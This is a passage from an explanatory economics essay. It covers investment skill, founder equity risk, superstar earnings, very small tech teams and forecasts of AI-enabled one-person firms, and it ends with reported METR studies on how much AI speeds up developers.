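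Frazzini and colleagues found that Buffett mostly bought shares in safe, profitable companies at low prices, and that such shares generally did well. Once they allowed for this, the advantage of his portfolio of listed shares fell from 5.8% a year to 0.3%. Berkshire's own advantage fell from 13.4% to 5.4%, which is too uncertain to distinguish from luck. They conclude that a mechanical rule combined with borrowing would have performed about as well. This takes little away from Buffett, because they built the rule with hindsight and left out trading costs. All three also worked for AQR, an investment firm that may use similar methods, so they had some incentive to show that rules can match a famous stock picker.

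### Managing other people's money

What a fund manager produces in a year is

value added = assets × (return before fees − return on a comparable index fund)

A manager who beats the index by 1% on $10 billion adds $100 million, while one who beats it by 10% on $1 million adds $100,000. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) gives the example of Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, Lynch beat the benchmark by 2% a month on about $40 million. In his last five, he beat it by only 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion, so the value he added rose from under $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

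Percentage returns usually shrink as a fund grows, because managers run out of their best ideas and their large purchases push up the price of what they buy. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) bases a model on this effect. Suppose a manager can beat the index by 4% on the first dollar, and the margin falls by one percentage point with every $1 billion invested.

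| Money in the manager's own picks | Margin over the index | Value added per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 3% | $30 million |
| $2 billion | 2% | $40 million |
| $3 billion | 1% | $30 million |
| $4 billion | 0% | $0 |

The manager does best by putting $2 billion into these picks. If the fee is 1%, clients keep adding money until the fund reaches $4 billion and they no longer expect to beat the index after fees. The manager puts the extra $2 billion into the index. The fund earns $40 million more than the index and collects $40 million in fees, so clients get what an index fund would have paid them. With a 2% fee, clients would stop at $2 billion and the fees would again come to $40 million. In this model, the fee rate therefore doesn't affect the manager's income, but skill does. A manager with twice the skill, who started with an 8% margin, would add $160 million, four times as much.

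Berk and Green's model explains two facts that many economists had taken as signs of foolish investors. Clients pour money into funds that have done well, and those funds then do no better than others. In the model, the second fact follows from the first because new money uses up the manager's advantage. The manager keeps all of the value added, and clients get only the market return.

Berk and van Binsbergen tested this on nearly 6,000 actively managed US funds between 1977 and 2011, using Vanguard's index funds of the time as the benchmark. The average fund, weighted towards long-lived funds, added about $3.2 million a year in 2000 dollars. About half of that came from spreading clients' money across many shares, which index funds also do, and half from choosing investments well. But the median fund lost about $20,000 a month, and only 43% of funds added anything. The top 1% added at least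 $7.8 million a month. The funds that had done best went on adding more than others for up to ten years, which is hard to explain by luck. After fees, the average client did not measurably gain or lose compared with the index funds.

These figures are for whole funds, and the fees also pay for offices, marketing and the fund company's profit, so they don't show what managers took home. The claim that size reduces returns is also in doubt. In the working paper *How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance?*, Reuter and Zitzewitz compared funds whose past returns fell just above and just below the cut-offs for a better rating from Morningstar, a firm that grades funds. Funds just above a cut-off attract much more money although they are hardly any better, so the comparison isolates the effect of size. Reuter and Zitzewitz found little evidence that the extra money hurt returns. In *Mutual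 Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, Farnsworth (2025) argues that Berk and Green mishandled changes in a fund's size that come from its own gains and losses. Berkshire's record loosely fits the idea that size hurts returns. It beat the market by about 34 percentage points a year from 1976 to 1980 and fell slightly behind from 2011 to 2015. Frazzini and colleagues think one reason may be that it grew too big to buy small companies.

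Value added in this sense is a private gain. When a manager buys a share that then rises, the seller misses the gain, so much of the $3.2 million came from other traders. Society benefits only if such trading makes prices more accurate and so steers money to better companies. Berk and van Binsbergen didn't try to measure that benefit.

### Selling part of the company

Founders can also fund growth by selling shares. A 20% stake in a $50 million firm is worth $10 million, five times as much as full ownership of a $2 million firm. Selling shares at a fair price does not by itself make a founder poorer. If a founder owns all of an $8 million firm and investors pay $2 million for new shares, the founder then owns 80% of a $10 million firm, which is still worth $8 million. Whether the founder gains depends on what the company does with the money, which mostly pays for staff and increasingly for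 AI systems that do some of the same work.

A founder can easily end up with a 20% stake. If two founders split a company equally, set aside a fifth of it for employees, and sell a fifth in each of three funding rounds, each is left with 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 20%.

The comparison between $2 million and $10 million leaves out the risk. If the larger firm either succeeds or ends up worthless, the two choices are equal on average when its chance of success is 20%. An investor with shares in a hundred startups can accept those odds, but a founder has only one company. Suppose the founder has $200,000 in savings besides the company. The small firm would multiply their wealth by 11, while the large one would either multiply it by 51 or leave it unchanged. A founder who followed the growth rule that applies to borrowing would want at least a 61% chance of success, since 51^0.61 ≈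 11. Founders and investors can therefore disagree about whether to sell early or keep growing even when they agree about the odds.

Hall and Woodward (2010), in *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, measured what founders backed by venture capital (money from investors who buy stakes in risky young companies) received over about twenty years. These founders take a salary below what they could earn elsewhere, plus a share of the company that pays off only if it goes public or another firm buys it on good terms. The average founder received $5.8 million when the company was sold or listed, but almost three-quarters received nothing and a few received more than a billion dollars. Hall and Woodward calculated that a founder with a fairly ordinary dislike of risk would value the whole prospect, at the start, at only slightly more than zero.

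This matches Graham's guess that the median founder gets nothing from the shares. Many founders get nothing partly because venture investors usually have the right to take their money back first. If a company raises $15 million and sells for $10 million, the founder's 20% stake may be worth nothing.

Founders face the most risk at the start. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton (2020) found that the cash pay of founders who run their companies rises substantially once the company has developed its first product. This early risk most deters people who would have to give up high salaries, and a shorter wait for the first product makes starting a company more attractive to them. Founders who are still in charge by then no longer rely entirely on their shares, although their pay comes from the investors' money and depends on keeping the investors' confidence.

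### Whether rich owners live off their capital

Business profits make up a large part of the highest incomes in the United States. Smith, Yagan and colleagues (2019), in *Capitalists in the Twenty-First Century*, argue that most of this income is a return to the owners themselves, although it looks like a return on their money. They studied pass-through businesses, which generally pay no corporate income tax and report their profits on the owners' personal tax returns. Doctors' practices and car dealerships are typical examples.

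Owners of such firms have a tax reason to call their pay profit. Stansbury notes in *Capitalists in the 21st Century*, a presentation of a draft of the study, that the top federal rate was 43.4% on wages and 39.6% on the profits of S corporations, a common type of pass-through firm. An owner who took $1 million as profit instead of salary would save $38,000. Among about 26,000 companies that switched to this form between 2001 and 2014, wage bills fell by about 2% of sales in the year of the switch, and profits rose by nearly as much.

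To find out how much profit depended on the owner, Smith and colleagues linked the tax records of 11 million firms to their owners and measured how profits changed when an owner retired or died early. Profits fell by about three-quarters, even though the buildings, equipment and cash stayed behind. If the profits had been purely a return on that capital, they should have changed little. Marginal Revolution's *How productive are owner-managers?* (2019) quotes an earlier draft that put the fall at 82% after the early death of an owner earning a million dollars or more. Smith and colleagues then treated three-quarters of all pass-through profit as a return to the owner, and concluded that the typical top earner in the United States gets most of their income from work and talent.

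The drop in profits is too large for most of these owners to be idle investors, but it doesn't follow that three-quarters of profits should be credited to the owner. If a dentist's surgery burned down and the dentist survived, profits might also fall by three-quarters, and the building and the dentist can't each account for three-quarters of the same profits. Inexperienced heirs might also explain part of the fall, since a widow who has never run a car dealership may take years to find a good manager.

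Smith and colleagues also define the owner's contribution broadly, as everything the owner can't sell or hand over. This includes skill and long hours, but also a contact at the town hall who steers contracts to the firm. They acknowledge, in a passage quoted by Retirement Income Journal, that the income could come from "socially beneficial hard work or socially harmful rent capture". Even if the owner was simply good at the job, losing them hurts society less than it hurts the firm, because many of its customers go to a competitor. The three-quarters figure measures how much the firm's profit depends on the owner, and the owner's value to everyone else could be much smaller.

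The study also provides little evidence about the very largest fortunes. These consist mostly of shares that have risen in value, and the gain doesn't appear on a tax return until the owner sells. A founder whose 20% stake grows from $10 million to $10 billion may report a modest income throughout, and the company's shares would probably keep most of their value after the founder's death.

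## Software and media: selling copies that cost almost nothing to make

Many of the founders whose stakes grew that much sold software. A firm that grows by hiring has to pay for every extra hour of work, whereas a software company spends most of its money before the first customer arrives. After that, the marginal cost of serving another customer is close to zero. Recordings, books and videos have the same cost structure. If F is the cost of making the first copy, then

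profit = price × customers − F

Suppose a developer spends $200,000 building an accounting program and charges $20 a month for it.

| Customers | First-year revenue | First-year profit | Building cost per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $24,000 | −$176,000 | $2,000 |
| 1,000 | $240,000 | $40,000 | $200 |
| 10,000 | $2.4 million | $2.2 million | $20 |

Growing from 1,000 customers to 10,000 multiplies profit by 55, because the developer spends the $200,000 only once. The consulting firm made the same $50 on every employee's hour no matter how large it grew.

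A large upfront cost also makes failure expensive. The developer needs 834 customers to recover the $200,000 in the first year, and would need more than eight years with only 100. A consultant whose clients leave can stop paying staff, but the developer has already spent the money and can rarely resell a program that few people want.

The marginal cost is never quite zero, since customers use servers and ask for help. If servers and support cost $2 a month for each of 10,000 customers, the first year's profit is still $1.96 million. The price is less certain, because AI coding tools reduce F for the developer's rivals too.

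### Why small differences in quality produce large differences in income

Sherwin Rosen set out the best-known explanation of very high earnings in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). He argued that income rises much faster than talent when buyers won't accept several mediocre performances in place of one excellent one, and one seller can serve a very large number of buyers at little extra cost.

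Buyers care so much about quality partly because every performance takes up their time, whether it is good or bad. Call the cost of that time s. If buyers value each unit of quality q at v dollars, they are equally happy with a good singer and a less good one when

price = v·q − s

Suppose each unit of a singer's quality is worth $1 to a listener, and an evening out takes $20 worth of the listener's time. A singer of quality 40 can charge $20. A singer of quality 44, who is 10% better, can charge $24, which is 20% more. A singer of quality 20 can't charge anything, because the evening is worth no more than the time it takes.

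A singer also puts in about the same effort for fifty listeners as for a thousand. But adding listeners eventually gets harder, because bigger halls are expensive and the sound is worse at the back. Let ε measure how easily a singer can add listeners, so that a singer who can charge 1% more will want to reach about ε% more people. Income after costs is then proportional to price^(1+ε), which gives the following results for the singer who is 10% better.

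| ε | Extra audience | Extra income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one small hall) | 0% | 20% |
| 1 | 20% | 44% |
| 4 | 107% | 149% |

Microphones, recordings and broadcasts all raise ε. The income gap between the two singers therefore widens even though neither has become any better.

When copies cost nothing to make, one seller could serve everyone. Suppose 10,000 customers each value one accounting program at $22 a month and a rival program at $20. The rival's maker would cut its price to almost nothing rather than lose every customer, so the maker of the better program can charge only about $2. It still wins all 10,000 customers and brings in about $240,000 a year, while the rival's maker brings in nothing. A 10% difference in quality decides who gets all the income, but that income is limited to the extra value the better program offers. Real software markets are less extreme because customers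 want different things, which leaves room for several sellers.

### What television did to entertainers' pay

Rosen's theory is hard to test because nobody can measure talent and compare it with income. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, avoided the problem by studying the spread of television. Before television, a successful American entertainer typically performed live for a few hundred people. Early stations increased that audience more than tenfold, but they had to film near their antennas, so each new station mainly increased the reach of local entertainers. Koenig used census data on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers to compare 722 local labour markets from 1940 to 1970, before and after stations opened.

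A new station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who earned enough to be in the top 1% of all US earners, from about 4% to 8%. The share between the 95th and 99th percentiles rose by about half, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Jobs paying between the 25th and 90th percentiles became less common, while low-paid jobs became more common. The number of entertainers fell by about 13% in areas that could receive a signal, with a margin of error from about 1% to 25%.

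The government chose the order in which stations opened mainly by fixed features such as population, which makes it less likely that they opened where entertainers were about to do well anyway. A better check comes from 1948, when regulators discovered an error in their model of signal interference and froze all new licences for four years. Top entertainers' pay did not change in the places that were next in line for a station. In the towns that did get stations, the share of top earners did not rise among doctors, engineers and managers. The videotape recorder, invented in 1956, let companies film in a few national centres, and by 1970 towns with early stations no longer had more highly paid entertainers than towns without.

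This is strong evidence that a larger reach can cause the pattern Rosen described. The census doesn't record exact pay at the very top, so Koenig could not measure how much the biggest stars gained. About 60% of the people on lists of 1950 television stars were already in the top tenth of earners in 1940, so most were already high earners before television made them stars. Entertainers' pay also doesn't measure the benefit to viewers, who could now watch better performers at home.

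The result does not extend to every occupation. In the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig explains that if two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person, the very good one earns at most twice as much as either. This limit applies to house painting, where two average painters can do about as well as one excellent painter, but not to comedy, where two mediocre comedians are a poor substitute for a good one.

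### Very small teams before generative AI

The messaging service WhatsApp is the most extreme well-documented case. In February 2014, Facebook announced that it would buy the company for about $16 billion, plus $3 billion in restricted stock for its founders and employees (Facebook, 2014). WhatsApp had more than 450 million monthly users. It had 55 founders and employees, according to Firstpost's *Biggest tech deal ever* (2014), so the deal came to about $345 million per person. *WhatsApp Milestone*, by Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, reports 32 engineers, or one for every 14 million users, and no spending on marketing. Two years earlier, Facebook had agreed to pay $1 billion for Instagram, a photo-sharing app with 13 employees, or about $77 million per employee.

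These figures are sale prices, and the companies had earned far less. Mangalindan (2014), in *Guess what?*, reports that WhatsApp had revenue of $10.2 million in 2013 and lost $138 million. Its revenue was about $185,000 per employee, less than the law offices in Garicano and Hubbard's study took in per lawyer in 1992. WhatsApp charged $1 a year after a free first year, so Facebook was paying for users and what they might be worth later. The price also moved with Facebook's shares, and by October the deal was worth $21.8 billion.

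The headcount also leaves out a lot of work by people outside the company. WhatsApp ran on phones and networks other companies had built, and its engineers used Erlang, a programming language Ericsson had developed for telephone equipment and released for free. Even so, the founders seem to have kept an unusually large share. A company with a small payroll has less need to sell shares to investors. IBTimes UK's *Factbox* puts Jan Koum's stake at about 45%, worth around $7 billion, and Brian Acton's at about 15%, though it says nobody knew for certain.

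Users probably gained far more from WhatsApp than it ever charged them. Sequoia says it could save people up to $150 a year in text-message charges. If the average user saved only $5, the total would have been about $2.2 billion a year, more than 200 times WhatsApp's revenue. But where people would have sent the same messages anyway, phone companies lost the money that users saved. Society gained from the messages that people would otherwise have found too expensive to send.

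### Copying a firm's procedures

Software can also multiply the work of people who don't sell software. *Scale without Mass* (Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues, 2007) describes how the pharmacy chain CVS investigated in 2002 why it was losing customers. Its computers checked each customer's insurance about an hour before pick-up, after the customer had left the shop. The check failed for 17% of prescriptions, and staff could not fix most of these without the customer. A team moved the check to when people handed in their prescriptions, and most of the problems turned out to be simple, such as a wrong date of birth. CVS then built the new order of steps into its software and had it running in more than 4,000 pharmacies within a year.

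If the change saved each pharmacy half an hour a day, the chain would save 2,000 hours a day, about as much as a full-time employee works in a year. The software has the same effect as a good decision at the top of Rosen's hierarchy, without the losses at each layer of managers. Employees who devise such a change rarely own it, so they can multiply their output enormously and keep almost none of the gain.

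A firm can copy its own procedures much more easily than its rivals can. In October 2000, the retailer Kmart announced a $1.7 billion programme to adopt many of the methods of Wal-Mart, which was far better at keeping its shelves stocked. A year later, Kmart wrote off $130 million of warehouses and computer systems, and in January 2002 it declared bankruptcy. Brynjolfsson, McAfee and colleagues note that at least 80% of the cost of such a project goes on training and practices specific to the firm, so buying Wal-Mart's software would not have given Kmart Wal-Mart's way of working.

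Case studies tend to feature successes and spectacular failures, but larger samples broadly support the idea. In *Information Technology, Firm Size, and Industrial Concentration*, Brynjolfsson, Jin and colleagues (2023) studied about 5,000 US firms and found that heavier use of information technology raised sales, especially at large firms. The effect on employment was small and disappeared in stricter tests. Sales grew faster than staff, so the share of revenue going to workers fell.

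The Becker Friedman Institute describes research on six rich countries in which the top 1% of firms' share of sales rose from about half in the 1950s to about 80% by the 2010s, while the largest firms' share of employment stayed at about half. Much of that rise came before companies had modern business software, so software can be only part of the cause. Retail and wholesale trade were exceptions, with employment also becoming concentrated in large firms. Chains such as CVS can copy a procedure for free but still need people in every shop.

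### How much of success is chance

Sequoia says that WhatsApp had more than a dozen direct competitors in January 2011, and that Botswana alone had 16 social messaging apps. Hardly anyone remembers the others, and some of them may have been nearly as good. Rosen thought stars are more talented than their rivals, if only slightly. But Adler has argued since 1985, including in *Stardom and Talent* (2005), that stars can emerge among equally talented artists. People enjoy music more when they know it well and can talk about it with others, so they benefit from liking whoever is already popular.

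Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how a song's popularity affects people's choices in the Music Lab experiment. They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and let them listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others were divided into eight groups, which the researchers called worlds, and also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in each world, so the researchers in effect ran the same market eight times.

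In all eight worlds, downloads were more unequal than among people who chose without seeing the counts. The same song could also do very differently in different worlds. Cornell Alumni Magazine quotes Watts's example of a song that came first in one world and 40th in another. Both effects were stronger in a second version of the experiment, which listed the songs by popularity. *The Economics of Superstars* attributes unequal success to differences in quality that buyers can see, so its theory can't explain why the winner changes from world to world.

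Success in the Music Lab experiment depended on quality as well as luck. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who could not see the download counts. By that measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, and luck mattered most in deciding which of the decent songs became hits. *Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, inverted the popularity ranking. Most songs kept some of their false success or failure, but the very best recovered in the long run.

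The experiment also had no prices, advertising or critics, and each person could take part only once. Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be stronger in real markets for culture, so luck may matter more there than it did in the experiment. It probably matters less for a product like the accounting program, because customers can check whether it gets their taxes right. Each new user of a messaging service makes it more useful to their friends, so an early lead that began by chance can turn into a real advantage.

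Skill can also matter over a career even when the success of any one product depends on luck. If a decent product has a 5% chance of becoming a hit, someone who releases ten has a 40% chance of at least one, provided the outcomes are independent. A musician can afford ten attempts, but most software developers cannot if each costs $200,000, so the cost of making the first copy limits who can keep trying.

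### Who controls access to customers

Anyone can publish code and media without asking permission, but they still have to reach an audience. Naval contrasts podcasts with television, where someone else decided who appeared and would have taken much of the money. He answers critics of Facebook, YouTube and Apple by saying that people keep using these platforms because the reach is worth it. That is a fair reason to use a platform, but it implies that the platform controls access to the audience.

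Some platforms charge for it directly. For most of the App Store's history, Apple took 30% of digital sales, and in 2021 it cut the rate to 15% for developers earning up to $1 million a year. Courts and regulators have since made Apple and Google loosen their terms in some countries. A fee on revenue takes the largest share of profit from products that are close to breaking even. For the developer with 1,000 customers, a 15% fee is $36,000, which cuts the first year's profit from $40,000 to $4,000. With 10,000 customers, a 30% fee is $720,000 and still leaves a profit of $1.48 million.

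A developer who sells through a website avoids the store's fee but still has to attract customers, often through search results or advertisements on social media. Because serving a customer costs almost nothing, a developer who charges $240 a year can spend nearly that much on advertising to win one who stays for a year. Rivals can do the same, and if they bid against each other for the same advertisements, most of the profit goes to the company selling the advertising space. WhatsApp avoided this expense because its users recruited one another.

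Platforms also decide what people see. Music Lab's results suggest that a store or feed that puts popular items at the top makes success more unequal and harder to predict, even if nobody intends it. A platform can also remove a product altogether. In August 2020, Apple removed the game Fortnite from its store after its maker, Epic Games, let players pay Epic directly. Fortnite did not return to American iPhones until May 2025.

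Entertainers on early local television had the same weakness. Koenig describes Korla Pandit, an organist in a jewelled turban who pretended to be Indian and had a popular show on the Los Angeles station KTLA. Readers of a local television magazine voted him the local personality who most deserved national recognition. After videotape moved filming to the national level, he tried and failed to become famous nationally. By the 1960s he was reportedly teaching piano and playing at shopping mall openings.

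## The view that AI lets one person do the work of a firm

WhatsApp reached 450 million users with 55 people, but those people still had to write the software, fix it, answer complaints and run the business. Some founders and investors believe that one person can now do all of this with AI, without hiring anybody. If they are right, a founder could produce as much as a whole company with almost no payroll.

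### The forecasts

Confino (2024), in *Could AI create a one-person unicorn?*, reported a conversation between Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit. Altman said that he and other technology chief executives had a betting pool on the year when a one-person company would first be worth $1 billion. He said such a company was "unimaginable without AI and now will happen". The investor James Currier told Confino that the tools were already good enough and only the right founder was missing. But Currier expected a team of three, because founders who work alone get lonely and make bad decisions.

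At Anthropic's 2025 developer conference, Mike Krieger asked his colleague Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, when the first billion-dollar company with one employee would appear. Amodei said 2026 and put the odds at 70% to 80%, according to 宝玉 in *A Conversation with Dario and Daniela Amodei*. InfoQ's *Anthropic's Code with Claude Announces Managed Agents, Proactive Workflows, Capability Curve* (2026) reports that he repeated the forecast in May 2026 and added that two-person companies built with AI had already passed $1 billion. CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on AI productivity* quotes his argument that a person with an idea used to spend years gathering the resources to carry it out, and now one person or a tiny team can start straight away.

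In *A Motorcycle for the Mind*, Naval (2026) guesses that programmers who direct many AI agents at once now get 5 to 10 times as much done as before. He thinks programmers differ from one another by far more than that, because some choose the right thing to build and others produce work worth nothing. In his view, AI can't make that choice because it has no desires of its own.

A company's value is a poor measure of how much work its founder gets done, as the price Facebook paid for WhatsApp showed. Readers would learn little about the typical founder from one highly successful company among millions of attempts. Even a company with no employees may depend on other people's labour. Dan Sutera, who co-founded the website design startup Muse, told Confino that a founder who reached $1 billion by using contractors should get an asterisk. Altman and Amodei sell the AI that such a founder would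 use, so they have a commercial reason to be optimistic.

Even before AI agents, one person could run a large online business for a while. Markus Frind was the only employee of the dating site Plenty of Fish in 2008, when it made $10 million in profit, but had about 75 employees when he sold it in 2015.

### Why firms exist

The economic case for the one-person firm starts from *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which the British economist Ronald Coase asked why, if markets work well, people take jobs instead of selling each piece of work to whoever pays most. Coase answered that using a market is costly because someone has to find a supplier, agree on a price and settle the terms for every task. An employer makes one contract with a worker and then gives instructions. But organising people inside a firm costs money too, and the cost rises as the firm grows. A firm therefore expands until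 the next task would cost as much to organise inside as to buy outside.

Suppose a founder whose time is worth $200 an hour needs a batch of product pages every week. The prices below are invented.

| Who writes the pages | Payment | Founder's time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer | $600 | 2 hours to find, brief and negotiate ($400) | $1,000 |
| Employee | $500 | 1 hour to instruct and check ($200) | $700 |
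| AI agent | $20 | 1 hour to instruct and check ($200) | $220 |

The employee is cheaper than the freelancer because the founder doesn't have to renegotiate every week, which is Coase's explanation for why firms exist. The AI agent removes nearly all of the payment but still takes an hour of the founder's own time, which is now 91% of the cost.

Under Coase's theory, AI agents could make firms smaller or larger. Agents that find suppliers, compare prices and draft contracts favour small firms by making it cheaper to buy from outside, while agents that schedule work and pass on information favour large firms by making it cheaper to organise people inside. A one-person firm needs cheaper coordination and also agents that do the work employees would have done.

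Farach (2026), in *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital*, works out what happens when AI makes coordination cheaper. Each person on a team takes up a fraction c of the manager's time, and AI reduces it:

c = c₀ / (1 + γK), so the span of control is 1/c = (1 + γK) / c₀

c₀ is the fraction without AI, K is the amount of AI and γ is how well AI reduces coordination. Farach's example is a newsroom where c₀ is 0.3, so an editor can direct about 3.3 reporters. With K = 5 and γ = 1, c falls to 0.05 and the editor can direct 20. The editor-in-chief can then manage the reporters without section editors. Farach argues that the same arithmetic applies to one worker directing agents, because each agent needs instructions and monitoring, and someone has to combine its work with the rest.

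Output rises proportionally less than the span of control. In Farach's equations, as in Lucas's model, output grows with the team's effective labour raised to a power below 1. If that power is 0.6, a team six times as large produces about 2.9 times as much.

Farach assumes that AI lowers coordination costs, so his equations can't show that it does. The best evidence he cites is from Ewens and Giroud (2025), who studied more than 3,100 listed US companies and found that they cut layers of management after adopting AI. Xu and colleagues (2025), whom he also cites, show how the opposite could happen in theory. If workers lose skills by relying on AI, they need more help, so a manager can direct fewer of them. The study of listed companies also doesn't show that one person can do the work of a firm, because a company with fewer managers, each directing more people, can employ as many workers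 as before.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, go further and suggest that a firm "may collapse to a single Director" who runs a swarm of agents. They expect AI to shrink the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can produce as cheaply as its larger rivals. The accounting program from earlier, for example, brings in $240 a year per customer. If selling and supporting it takes five employees at $150,000 each, the developer needs 3,125 customers just to pay them. If agents do the same jobs for $30,000 a year in total, 125 customers are enough. Products for very small groups of customers then become worth making, which Naval also expects.

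In Catalini and colleagues' account, people still have to decide what the agents should do, check the result and accept responsibility if it is wrong. In a one-person firm, the founder does all of this.

### The cost of checking

The theory of Catalini and colleagues rests on two costs for each task:

cost to automate = complexity / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to check = wage × feedback time / experience

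Knowledge includes public information and the firm's own data. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether the work was right. It is milliseconds for a program that won't compile and years for a venture capital investment. Experience shortens the wait, because an expert can often see what will go wrong before it does.

Doubling the computing power halves the cost of automating a task but doesn't change the cost of checking it. Suppose an agent does a task for $40 and a person spends $50 of their time checking it, for a total of $90. With a hundred times as much computing power, the agent's cost falls by 99% to $0.40, but the total falls by only 44% to $50.40.

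Using a more experienced expert doesn't necessarily make checking cheaper, because pay may rise faster than speed. Suppose speed rises in proportion to experience, and wages rise with experience to the power 1.5. Someone with four times the experience then checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour, so each check costs twice as much.

Catalini and colleagues regard a task as safe to delegate when an agent is cheaper than a person and checking its work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. They worry most about tasks that agents do cheaply but people can't afford to check, because competition pushes firms to delegate those as well. Suppose a 15-minute review costs a founder $50, and 4% of tasks contain an error that does $2,000 of damage. Skipping the review then costs $80 a task on average, so reviewing is cheaper. But if customers bear nine-tenths of the damage,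 skipping costs the founder only $8. The founder saves $42 a task by skipping the review, while customers lose $72. A higher multiplier for the founder can therefore leave the founder and customers worse off in total, which is why Catalini and colleagues want stricter liability laws.

Their conclusion that human checking limits growth is partly true by definition. Once a computer can do a check, such as running a test that a program either passes or fails, they count it as execution rather than verification, so whatever verification remains is work for people. How much remains is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't follow from the theory.

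### How much work one person can review

Suppose an agent takes five hours to do a task and the founder takes 15 minutes to review it. In an eight-hour day, the founder can review 32 tasks, or 160 agent-hours of work, which is the output of 20 agents working eight hours each. Review time limits the founder's span of control, as time spent answering questions limits a manager's. If each review takes an hour, the founder can review only eight tasks, or 40 agent-hours of work.

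Briefing the agents and sending work back also take time.

| Founder's time per task | Tasks accepted per day | Agent-hours of accepted work |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes of review | 32 | 160 |
| 15 minutes of briefing and 15 of review | 16 | 80 |
| The same, when half of all attempts fail review | 10.7 | 53 |
| 1 hour of review | 8 | 40 |

The multiplier also depends on how long each task would have taken without AI. In the top row, it is 20 if each task would have taken five hours by hand, but 4 if each would have taken one hour, because the founder then completes 32 hours' worth of work in a day. If reviewing a one-hour task also takes an hour, the founder gains nothing.

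Giving agents longer tasks helps only if review time grows more slowly than the work. For some jobs, review time hardly grows at all. Catalini and colleagues mention mathematical proofs and protein shapes, where people can confirm an answer without retracing how the machine found it. But a contract ten times as long takes about ten times as long to read.

Founders can also review only a sample of the agents' work, and Catalini and colleagues think this is inevitable as agents do more. Reviewing one task in four would let the founder in the top row direct 640 agent-hours a day, but three-quarters of the errors would reach customers.

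### Amdahl's law

Some of a founder's work never reaches an agent at all. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out how much a program gains from extra processors when only part of it can use them, and the same formula applies to a working day:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster and s is how many times as fast it becomes. If a founder can delegate 80% of the work and that part becomes ten times as fast, the whole job becomes 3.6 times as fast. If the delegated part becomes a hundred times as fast, the whole job becomes 4.8 times as fast. The overall speedup can never exceed 5, because the other 20% takes as long as before. For Naval's 5-10x to hold, 80% to 90% of a programmer's old hours would have to disappear, with no new hours added for review.

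Amodei uses the same law. In the talk that 宝玉 wrote up, he said that a team able to write three or four times as many software changes is soon held back by other things, such as security, checking and design quality.

Amdahl's law applies when a job needs all its parts in fixed proportions. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses a more general formula for AI researchers. METR (2026) splits their time into coding and everything else:

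speed-up = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

β is the share of time that went on coding before AI, and g is how much faster coding has become. σ measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of the other. With σ = 0 the formula becomes Amdahl's law. If β is 80%, it gives the following results.

| σ | Speed-up when coding is 10 times as fast | Limit as coding time falls to zero |
|---|---|---|
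| 0 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 1 | 6.3 | none |
| 2 | 8.2 | none |

METR doesn't know which value is right for AI research, so it tries a range. The right value must differ between jobs. Someone selling a phone game can make up for weak design judgement by releasing ten versions and keeping the one players like, but an engineer designing a bridge can't make up for a missing safety review with more drawings. The limit of five is therefore realistic for some founders and much too low for others.

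### What happens when people work with agents

Most of the measurements are of programmers. METR ran the best-known experiment in early 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI on. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%, although the developers thought it was speeding them up. The tools of early 2025 were far weaker than those of late 2026, so the result is weak evidence about today's agents. The experiment is still useful as evidence that people misjudge how much AI helps them.

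METR (2026) published results from a second experiment in February. Developers returning from the first experiment took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. Taking 18% less time per task means finishing about 22% more tasks in the same hours. Even a 38% reduction, the most favourable end of the returning developers' range, would mean only 61% more tasks, whereas Naval's figure would mean 400% to 900% more.

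The second experiment probably understates the gain. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) explains that it broke down because developers refused to work without AI, even for the comparison. The people and tasks that gain most from AI were therefore the most likely to drop out. Timing one task at a time also works better for a developer who does one thing at a time than for one who starts five agents and reviews them in turn. METR thinks developers gained more in early 2026 than a year before, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes it calling its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more.

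People's own estimates are higher. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier experiment. A first look at respondents' publications also suggested that the highest estimates were too high. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied on a survey of its own staff, which METR (2026) judged to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

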